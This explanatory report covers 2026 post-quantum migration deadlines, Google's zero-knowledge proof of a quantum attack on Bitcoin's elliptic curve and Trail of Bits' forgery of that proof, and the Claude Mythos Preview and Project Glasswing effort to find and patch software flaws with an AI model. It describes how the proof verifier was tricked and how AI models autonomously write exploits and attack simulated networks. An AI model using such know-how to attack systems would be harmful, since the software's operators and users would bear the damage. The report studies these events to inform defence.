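
If the server doesn't support the new method, the two sides use the old one, and the browser's upgrade has protected nothing.

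This resembles the game between the hospital and the laboratory, in which hardening was worthwhile only if both did it, but a software update costs much less. If a protected connection is worth 10 and a routine update costs 0.5, the hospital should update if it sees even a 5% chance that the laboratory will. Browser makers and companies like Cloudflare could therefore start without waiting for assurances. In 2022, Cloudflare switched on post-quantum encryption for every website it serves, and by April 2026 over 65% of the human traffic it received used the new method. Links between company offices were much further behind because equipment from many different makers has to work together. That spring, Cloudflare announced that its version for these links worked with Cisco's and Fortinet's.

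Signatures are a harder problem. A computer that accepts both old and new signatures is no safer than before, because an attacker with a quantum computer would forge the old kind. It becomes safe only when it refuses old signatures, and then it can't deal with anyone who hasn't upgraded. Cloudflare says websites can't refuse them yet because they have to keep serving old browsers. After turning off the old method, an organisation also has to replace every password and access token that passed through the old system. An organisation that moves early faces a lot of disruption and gains little until its partners follow, so a common date is useful.

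### The deadlines

NIST's draft plan would discourage the weaker versions of today's public-key methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035 (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026, *ECDSA.Fail*). On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed an order with earlier dates (Federal Register, 2026). The order covers the civilian agencies' most important systems, and Vought's memo two days later gave agencies until 2035 for the rest. It also told officials to propose a rule that would hold contractors to the new standards by the end of 2030.

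Military and intelligence systems follow the NSA's timetable. According to Stern's (2026) slides on that timetable, all of them should resist quantum attack by 2031. Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography* gives 2035, a date from an older presidential memorandum. Britain's NCSC set its dates in March 2025.

| Set by | Applies to | Target |
|---|---|---|
| NIST (draft) | Users of its standards | Discourage weaker versions after 2030, end use after 2035 |
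| White House | Most important civilian systems | Key exchange by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 |
| NSA | National security systems | New purchases from 2027, all systems by 2031 |
| NCSC | British organisations | Plan by 2028, most urgent upgrades by 2031, finish by 2035 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| Cloudflare | Its own products | 2029 |

On 25 March 2026 Google set a 2029 timeline for moving to post-quantum cryptography, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google sets 2029 timeline for post-quantum cryptography migration* (2026). Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* said the company hoped to give the whole industry "clarity and urgency". Thirteen days later Cloudflare chose the same year, so a supplier to both companies can now plan for one date. Cloudflare also published its steps towards that date, including post-quantum signatures for visitors' connections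 by mid-2027 and for its corporate network service by early 2028.

Unlike the year 2000 deadline, these dates are all guesses about when an attacker will be ready. The first owner of a suitable machine might keep it secret and use it to read other people's messages. Sophie Schmieg of Google, whom Cloudflare cites, compared this to the Allies' reading of German Enigma messages in the Second World War.

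### What Google announced

A qubit is the quantum version of a bit. Physical qubits are error-prone, so a quantum computer combines many of them into one reliable logical qubit. Toffoli gates are the operations that largely determine how long a calculation takes. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gives two designs for finding a 256-bit private key. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The best earlier designs each kept only one of these numbers low. One needed 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion gates, and another needed about 200 million gates but more than twice as many qubits.

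The team estimated that either design would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits of the superconducting kind that Google builds. If each gate takes 15 microseconds, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes and 90 million about 23. Half the work doesn't depend on the victim, so an attacker could do it in advance and find a private key about nine minutes after first seeing the matching public key. A Bitcoin payment can reveal the payer's public key, and the network takes ten minutes on average to record the payment, so a fast enough attacker could redirect the money before then.

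A warning can't help owners who have lost the keys to their bitcoin, because they can't move it to safety. About 1.7 million bitcoin use an early type of locking script that exposes the public key. The team thinks up to 2.3 million vulnerable bitcoin may be dormant, some because the owners lost their keys.

A quantum computer that can break today's encryption is still a long way off. Google's best processor, Willow, has 105 physical qubits, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, but the researchers warned against expecting gradual progress.

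Craig Gidney, who designed the circuits, had found the improvement about a year earlier. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he recalled that he meant to publish it as usual but met objections. Publishing the details might help an attacker, but without the result, people might overestimate the size of the machine needed and put off upgrading. Babbush's team compared the problem to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which finders keep hard-to-fix flaws secret for longer. They also worried about false alarms, because cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence and anyone could hurt them by inventing a breakthrough. The compromise was to publish the numbers with a proof. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026), Google said it had consulted the US government and urged other teams to do the same.

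### What the proof establishes

Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it possessed a circuit, meaning a list of quantum operations, that adds two points on the curve Bitcoin uses. Adding points is the most expensive part of the attack, and an ordinary computer can simulate this kind of circuit. Google wrote a public program that takes the secret circuit and does four things:

1. It calculates a digital fingerprint of the circuit and publishes it, so Google can't swap in a different circuit later.
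2. It uses the contents of the circuit to generate 9,024 random test inputs. Changing the circuit changes the tests, so Google couldn't choose easy ones.
3. It runs the circuit on each input and checks every answer.
4. It counts the qubits and Toffoli gates, and stops if there are too many.

Google ran this program inside a "zero-knowledge virtual machine", software that produces a short proof that a program ran to the end on some hidden input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

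A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about one in 2¹³⁰. A circuit that is wrong less often is good enough, because errors on 1% of inputs make the whole attack fail at most 1% of the time.

Anyone can work out from there how many gates and qubits the full attack needs. It takes 28 point additions, and each needs a table lookup that uses 3 × 2¹⁶ = 196,608 Toffoli gates. The smaller circuit uses at most 2.7 million gates per addition, so the total is at most 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million, which is within the announced 90 million. The circuit uses at most 1,175 qubits and the lookup adds 16, for a total of at most 1,191.

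The proof doesn't cover the estimates of 500,000 physical qubits and nine minutes, which depend on assumptions about hardware, such as one error per thousand operations. It also doesn't show when someone will build the machine. A reader has to trust that Google's checking program and the virtual machine have no serious bugs. The final step of the proof relies on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could forge it. The team called this "a practical irony", and it is harmless until such a computer exists.

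### The forged proof

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published its own proof, which Google's original verifier accepted. It described a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, an implausibly good result. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains how its researcher Keegan Ryan produced the proof without any advance in quantum computing.

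Google's program skipped some routine safety checks, presumably because each check made the proof slower to produce. Every operation in a circuit carries a number for its type, and the program didn't check that the number was valid. Ryan gave his Toffoli gates invalid numbers, chosen so that the program performed each gate but jumped past the instruction that counted it. His circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates. The program also didn't check that a gate's inputs and output were different qubits. By using the same qubit for all three, Ryan could reset it to zero. A real quantum gate can't do this because it has to be reversible.

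Google repaired the program and published new proofs. The public record of the paper by Babbush and colleagues lists a 15 April revision that "patches software bug enabling exploit against ZKP soundness". The same circuits passed the repaired checks.

The forgery showed that someone without a good circuit could have passed the original test, but it did not show that Google lacked one. Until the repair, the proof was weaker evidence than it appeared, and outsiders were relying on Google's reputation. A dishonest forger could have used the same trick to announce a fake breakthrough and frighten cryptocurrency investors. Ryan found the bugs only because Google had published the program and good instructions for using it. He concluded that such proofs shift trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and the people who build proof systems.

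### How long the secret lasted

On 1 June, two months after the announcement, Schrottenloher published a full design with code. It used about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. This was better evidence for Google's claim than the proof, because other researchers could read the circuits and see why they worked. Gidney congratulated him and explained that he had combined methods from earlier papers. One of these, which Google had published four months before the proof, was about an unrelated quantum algorithm. It included a more efficient way to multiply numbers, and multiplication also takes up the largest share of the computation in adding points.

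The announcement also prompted an open contest to design better circuits, which more than 100 people entered with the help of AI agents. Long and colleagues scored each circuit by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the best score was less than half that of Google's circuit. The contest task was slightly easier than the real attack, but a circuit adapted for the attack still beat Google's on both measures, with 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates per addition.

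Estimates of the physical machine's size also fell. On the same day as Google's announcement, the quantum computing company Oratomic published an estimate for machines that use neutral atoms as qubits. The atoms can be moved next to one another, so error correction needs far fewer physical qubits, about three or four per logical qubit. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites a September estimate for trapped ions.

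| Estimate | Type of machine | Physical qubits | Time to find one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March 2026 | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| Oratomic, March 2026 | Neutral atoms | About 26,000 (10,000 if slower) | Days |
| September 2026 | Trapped ions | 20,000 | 26 days |

The smaller machines are too slow to steal a payment in progress, but they could break a key that stays in use for years, such as one that signs software updates. Long and colleagues cite a forecast that puts the first attack on a 256-bit key between 2027 and 2033. Gidney puts the chance of a suitable machine within years above 10% but does not consider it likely.

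### Whether the proof helped

Nobody can use the secret design without a large quantum computer, so keeping it secret would have helped only if the secret had lasted until someone built one, but it lasted two months. Gidney gives three reasons to expect the same next time, and concludes that "we should just publish openly." Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and governments can also learn from the proof whom to threaten for the details.

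His argument against secrecy is convincing, but the proof was still better than saying nothing. In late 2025 Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, predicted that experts would stop publishing estimates of the qubits and gates needed to break encryption, for fear of helping adversaries. Operators needed those numbers, but not the circuit, to plan their upgrades, and they got them in March.

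It is less clear whether the proof is what persuaded people. Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, treated Google's result and Oratomic's neutral-atom result as equally startling. Cloudflare moved its deadline a week after both and called the neutral-atom estimate the bigger breakthrough, although Oratomic had also left out crucial details. Cloudflare evidently trusted the researchers because they had a good record and had explained their general approach. Google had set its own 2029 date before the proof appeared.

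The proof created only limited common knowledge. Everyone could see that Google had published it and could in principle check it, but few people can judge a quantum circuit simulator, so most relied on experts. Even a perfect proof shows only that the threat is real. A bank deciding when to refuse old signatures needs to know whether its customers and suppliers will be ready, and the matching 2029 dates are better evidence of that.

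The method might suit an ordinary software flaw better, because the secret only has to last until operators patch. In 2008 it could have shown doubtful operators that Kaminsky's DNS attack worked, and two months of secrecy would have covered the four weeks before his talk. But such a proof has to state which program the attack breaks and what it achieves, and Madhavapeddy's AI agents needed only about that much information to find the flaw in his library.

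## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, 2026

On 7 April 2026, a week after Google published its quantum proof, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find software flaws and build working exploits for them. Google had warned about a machine that nobody had built, but Anthropic's model already existed, and the company expected other developers to have similar ones before long. Anthropic kept the model from the public and, in a programme called Project Glasswing, gave access to organisations whose software much of the world runs, which gave them a head start on finding and fixing their own flaws.

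### A model held back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that Anthropic did not train to hack. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) attributes the model's hacking ability to better reasoning about code. A user gives the model a short instruction and access to a program. The model reads the code, guesses where the program might fail, tests those guesses and returns a report with a working exploit.

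Anthropic had asked its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in OpenBSD that let anyone crash a server by sending it a few pieces of data. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, checked this claim against OpenBSD's public records and found a repair dated 25 March in code about 27 years old.

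The twelve launch partners were Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud division, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. All twelve could use the model to search their own code and open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It widened access in stages.

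| Date in 2026 | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| March | Many of the launch partners, privately |
| 7 April | All launch partners and more than 40 unnamed organisations |
| 19 May | IBM |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public, to Claude Fable 5, with safeguards |

The June group brought in more organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack on the organisation could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

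In the same announcement, Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. One week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class that passes some requests to a weaker model. Presumably the safeguards were nearly ready on 2 June, but organisations outside the programme could not have planned for a release that soon.

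### How predictable the jump was

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had been tracking the models' hacking ability since 2023. It estimates how long each test task would take a human expert, then calculates the longest tasks a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete autonomously was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year, task length would increase by a factor of about 2.8 at the first rate and about 5.9 at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, so the tests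 could no longer measure its limit.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and drew a trend line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Anyone who had extended the line would have expected a model this good around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

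There had been other signs. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* pointed to sophisticated hacking by models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Opus 4.6 in February. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Mythos was in line with the trend after accounting for developers' renewed ability to build larger models, which was itself a break in trend. People who followed the tests could therefore see that a shock was coming, but unlike banks preparing for the year 2000, they had no date from which to plan backwards.

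Epoch AI's estimate covers exploitation, the step from a known flaw to a working attack. Epoch AI found the gain in discovering flaws much harder to judge. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws published was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners also had large budgets for the search, and earlier models with the same budgets might have found many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

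The test on curl, a code library that many programs use to transfer data, also suggests a modest gain. Its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms, partly because it can check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

Better exploitation shortens the patch gap, so operators have to install updates sooner. Vendors need people to handle the additional reports that result from better discovery.

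AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could solve a year earlier. It was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six of ten. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore show a threat to small, poorly defended networks that an attacker has already entered, but they provide little evidence about well-defended ones.

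### How long the head start lasted

Competing models arrived quickly. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that by mid-May, outside testing suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. Epoch AI later explained that many comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests too easy to separate the two models. On ExploitBench, a harder test of exploit writing, Mosk reports scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5.

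OpenAI could still decide who used its least restricted model. Developers of open-weight models cannot, because anyone can download and run the models. Users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

| Open-weight model | How it compared | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Level with closed models released four to seven months earlier | AISI |
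| Kimi K3, summer 2026 | Better than GLM-5.2, far behind the leading US models | AISI and its US counterpart |
| GLM-5.3, autumn 2026 | Where the best closed models were six to seven months earlier | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights published in November 2026 | Comparable to Claude Mythos 5 of June 2026 | AISI |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also reported gaps. The most important result is from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), because Mythos 5 is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview. AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with better security than the old ones, and neither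 model completed the hardest.

By this measure the head start ended in November, seven months after Anthropic's announcement. Launch partners that started in March had about eight months, and organisations that joined in June had about five. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, so the first open-weight one came slightly sooner than that.

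Attackers may not need much money either. In July, AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the question of who should have access to Mythos irrelevant. Restricting a model can only delay attackers, but a delay is useful if vendors and operators make enough repairs in the meantime. The DNS vendors had needed fourteen weeks for one flaw, and Project Glasswing had to deal with thousands.

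### From suspected flaw to patch

While the partners searched their own software, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic reported the progress of those findings on 22 May:

1. The model had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious, meaning of high or critical severity.
2. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws and 1,094 (62.4%) to be serious ones.
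3. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, and another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting.
4. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530.

If the unchecked findings hold up as well as the checked ones, the 6,202 findings include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still well within the 90-day limit, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers had more work than they could handle.

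The later figures cover flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three flaws a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog even if Anthropic stopped reporting. They will probably work faster, since many of the reports were recent and they had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports.

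Outsiders have found problems with the figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws at the time, but the ledger showed only 202. He also calculated that maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of Anthropic's findings. That is a harsh way to count, because the total includes every crash or guess that Claude produced, before anyone checked it (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

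Garrity also doubted the claim that over 90% of checked findings were real, because Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries from the ledger. Anthropic may have withdrawn some entries only because someone had edited them, which gives an entry a new digital fingerprint. But the rate does overstate the model's performance in another way, because it counts flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix. In November Anthropic lowered several of its totals after finding that many reports were duplicates.

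His most useful finding is that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. If nearly all of a maintainer's 40 reports are rated serious, the ratings don't help the maintainer decide which to fix first.

### Why maintainers asked for fewer reports

Until early 2026, maintainers could dismiss most AI-generated reports at a glance. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel told an interviewer that the reports had become good: "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched." Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, said he was spending hours a day on them. An accurate report takes more of a maintainer's time than a bad one, because someone has to reproduce the problem, write a patch that breaks nothing else, and release it.

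A volunteer who can fix two flaws a week but receives five reports a week would have 30 reports waiting after ten weeks. A new report would then wait 15 weeks, or 105 days, for a patch, so a finder with a 90-day limit would publish the details before users had a patch. Sending two reports a week would produce just as many patches, and no deadline would pass. This is a good reason for maintainers to ask Anthropic to slow down, as several did.

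Slower reporting is risky because someone else may find the flaws Anthropic has not yet reported. Garrity counted 18 flaws that already had patches when Anthropic reported them. Reporting the worst flaws first is therefore important, and it requires reliable severity ratings.

Companies that fix their own code have less of this problem. In May, Anthropic said customers of its Claude Security tool had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model, Opus 4.7. These customers knew the code and could pay people to work on it.

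Anthropic promised 25 times as much in credits for using its model as in donations to open-source security groups. That ratio slightly understates its support for fixing flaws, because many partners also use the model to write patches. But someone who knows the project still has to review and release each patch, and credits do not pay for that person's time. Anthropic has since formed a partnership with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that will help maintainers sort through reports. In June, it said it was discussing with others how to expand reviewing and patching, and that it planned to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

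### What changed at the partner companies

Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, studied the programme's effects using the public records of 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026.

Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms, the launch partners and IBM, with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. He chose Chinese firms because Anthropic bars them from all its models, so they could not have used Mythos Preview. He could not be sure of this for most other large firms, because they might have joined Glasswing in June and Anthropic did not name the new members.

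His method compares growth rates. If the partners' monthly count of published flaws had risen by a factor of 2.4 while the Chinese firms' count rose by a factor of 1.2, he would attribute a doubling to the programme. He estimated that the programme actually increased the partners' count by about 120%, or 36 extra flaws a month for each partner, on top of an average of 29. The number of flaws that could do the most damage rose by a factor of about 2.5, so the increase didn't consist of trivial findings.

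Mosk checked several other explanations. A test using a false launch date a year earlier showed no effect, and the result did not depend on any single partner. The median time between reserving a flaw's catalogue number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms weren't just clearing old reports. The average partner's own staff found about 32 flaws a month after gaining access, up from four.

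The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms, the partners' disclosures rose by only about 40%, though that comparison must end in May, before the programme expanded. Reports to the partners from outsiders, who did not have Mythos Preview, also roughly tripled. Most of these came from people with no recorded finds in 2024. Better public AI models probably contributed, and may also explain part of the rise that Mosk attributes to Mythos Preview.

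The extra work did not slow repairs. Mosk looked at flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. The partners fixed these as quickly as before or slightly faster, and he ruled out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions also passed on fixes for the partners' flaws as quickly as before. But his data include only flaws that vendors had disclosed. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Many of the rest may still be waiting for a patch.

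### Where the outside researchers went

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found flaws in 2024, to see what they did once the partners could search their own code with a better tool.

The 981 researchers who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch than would otherwise have been expected. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code, and were no more likely to stop working. Companies outside the programme may therefore have benefited somewhat from it. However, the drop amounts to about one flaw per researcher every two years, and part of it may continue a decline that began in 2025.

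### Did attackers have less to use?

The partners' new disclosures could have helped attackers, since each one revealed a flaw that many users had yet to patch. Mosk looked at how often attackers exploited the partners' flaws and compared the change with that for the two groups of firms.

| Share of partners' flaws that attackers used | Change relative to Chinese firms | Change relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms |
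|---|---|---|
| Within one month of publication | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points, from 1.6% (could be chance) |
| Within three months | Down 0.8 points, from 1.7% (could be chance) | Down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |
| By the day of publication | Down 0.8 points, from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% |

The share of flaws exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms' flaws. Mosk calls the fall only suggestive, partly because it rests on few cases. In the months he compared, attackers exploited just eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of publication.

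Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's newly published flaws within three months. If the partners publish 380 flaws a month, that is 1.7% of them. If they publish 760 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share halves, although customers face as many attacks as before. The study therefore offers no evidence that the extra disclosures caused more attacks, but it doesn't show that the programme prevented any. Because the count is so small, Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a smaller change in either direction.

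A reduction might still come. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, and it takes time for those exploits to run out.

Mosk's data also end at the vendor's patch and don't cover whether operators installed it. This is the study's main limitation, because many operators patch slowly, and more than twice as many disclosures means more patches to install. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw by themselves within a year, and a 20% chance of exploiting it once a patch reveals it. Publishing the patch then reduces the number of victims only if more than 75% of operators install it in time. If good AI models raise attackers' chance of finding the flaw by themselves to 15%, the threshold falls to 25%. Open-weight models therefore make it more important to publish patches, even though they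 also help attackers study the patches.

### Who received only the warning

All of Anthropic's named launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic, a private company, decided who would be protected first, and Mosk compares the effect to an export control. Chinese and Russian firms could not join at any stage, though they have customers in other countries. Many of the flaws in Chinese products in Mosk's data were in routers and cameras, which are also sold abroad.

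Anthropic had good reason to limit the first group. Anyone who stole or misused access could have attacked a great many systems, and each extra organisation adds some risk, as each extra member of an embargo does. Choosing firms whose code many others run also spreads the benefit. A hospital doesn't need Mythos Preview to install a Microsoft patch for a flaw that Microsoft found with it. But the programme doesn't help secure the hospital's printers if they come from a small company that was left out.

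Small vendors and vendors in excluded countries learned on 7 April that attackers would soon have better tools, but could not use the best one to prepare. They could still find many flaws with models already on sale. Anthropic began offering Claude Security to business customers that spring, and Fable 5 followed in June, though neither was available in China. Chinese vendors could use Chinese models, which were months behind. Vendors could also lose access, as when the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

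Anthropic's secrecy about who had joined also limited how much the warning could help companies coordinate. Everyone could see the announcement, and Axios reported that companies and governments around the world were asking for access, so the danger was close to common knowledge, at least among large organisations. But a printer company that used someone else's file-unpacking code could not tell whether its supplier was among the 200 or so members, so it did not know whether to expect a patch. If Anthropic had named the vendors that agreed to be named, their customers would have known more, but attackers would also have known which products to study before the patches arrived.

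Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, thought Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview with safeguards that at first refused too many hacking requests. He argued that a developer learns more about a model when many people use it. OpenAI took roughly this approach with GPT-5.5, keeping a less restricted version for vetted security workers, and no catastrophe followed, which is some evidence for Barak's view. But Mythos Preview was considerably better at writing exploits, so a failure of its safeguards would have done more harm. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 two months later suggests that the two companies disagreed mainly about timing.

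### Whether the warning was advertising

Calling a model too dangerous to sell also promotes it as very good. Willison acknowledged that this is "a great way to build buzz" but thought the caution was justified. His evidence included the remarks by Kroah-Hartman and Stenberg, neither of whom worked for Anthropic.

A month after the launch, some security experts thought governments and banks had overreacted, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier tools at finding flaws in curl. But curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so his result is weak evidence about neglected code.

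Anthropic has an interest in attention, which is a reason to rely on tests the company did not run, though it does not make the warning false. AISI's tests and Epoch AI's index both support the claim about exploits. The claims about discovery are less well supported, because Anthropic's figures depend partly on Claude's own severity ratings. If a developer exaggerates, operators may take its next warning less seriously.

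In the autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, reconsidered his view that the alarm had been excessive (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). He had argued a few weeks earlier that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, and that little had changed in the month since its release. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine".

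A run of serious disclosures followed, including the PHP flaw, and people called it "Black October". Lambert still largely stood by his argument, but he was nervous about it and thought "fine" might understate the cost and hard work ahead. Nobody has established how many of October's flaws or attacks involved open-weight models.

Even a quiet September would not have settled the question, because by then the partners had spent about six months finding and patching flaws, and maintainers had fixed several hundred more. An attacker with the same model in April would have found all of those flaws open. As with the year 2000 repairs, a mild outcome could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the preparation worked, and Mosk's data do not yet distinguish between the two.

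## Government warnings and patch deadlines in 2026

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of the largest American banks in Washington. Project Glasswing gave about 200 organisations access to the model. Everyone else had to rely on warnings, and governments issued several over the next three months. The US government also ordered its agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days.

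### The bank chiefs' meeting

According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), Bessent and Powell summoned the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, among others, to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Regulators consider all the banks on the list important to the stability of the financial system. Many of the executives were already in town for an industry group meeting.

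The bank chiefs heard the warning together, so each knew the others had heard it. Some preparations depend on that shared knowledge. For example, if one bank has to disconnect its systems during an attack, the others can keep paying its customers only if the banks have agreed beforehand how to do it.

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the company was fighting the label in court, so a bank chief might have seen a warning about its model as part of that dispute. Some of Bloomberg's sources thought Powell's participation ruled out that interpretation. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend, but Anthropic had publicly named his bank as a Glasswing partner, so the bank clearly knew about the model.

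The meeting was private, but the press had reported it by 10 April. Smaller banks, suppliers and shareholders then knew that the big banks had been warned, and the big banks' chiefs were aware of this. After that, no chief whose bank suffered a break-in could claim not to have known of the danger. As in the 1990s, the fear of looking careless gave boards a reason to act. The leak did little harm, because Anthropic had publicly described the model's abilities on the day of the meeting.

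The report did not reveal what precautions Bessent and Powell had asked for, or whether any bank had promised anything. The danger had become close to common knowledge in the industry, but a regional bank could learn only that the government was alarmed, not what the large banks would do about it. The hospital and the laboratory in the example each needed to know about the other's response before paying for its own.

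The Bank of Canada also met the country's main banks and financial firms on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned to meet the heads of banks and insurers. New York's financial regulator later advised the firms it supervises to review whether they needed to find and fix flaws faster.

### The patch wave and the Five Eyes statement

On 1 May the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, told all organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent software updates as AI uncovers old flaws in quick succession. The warning came in a blog post by its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, who blamed technical debt, the insecure or outdated code that organisations have put off replacing. Computer Weekly quoted his prediction of a "forced correction" across every kind of software.

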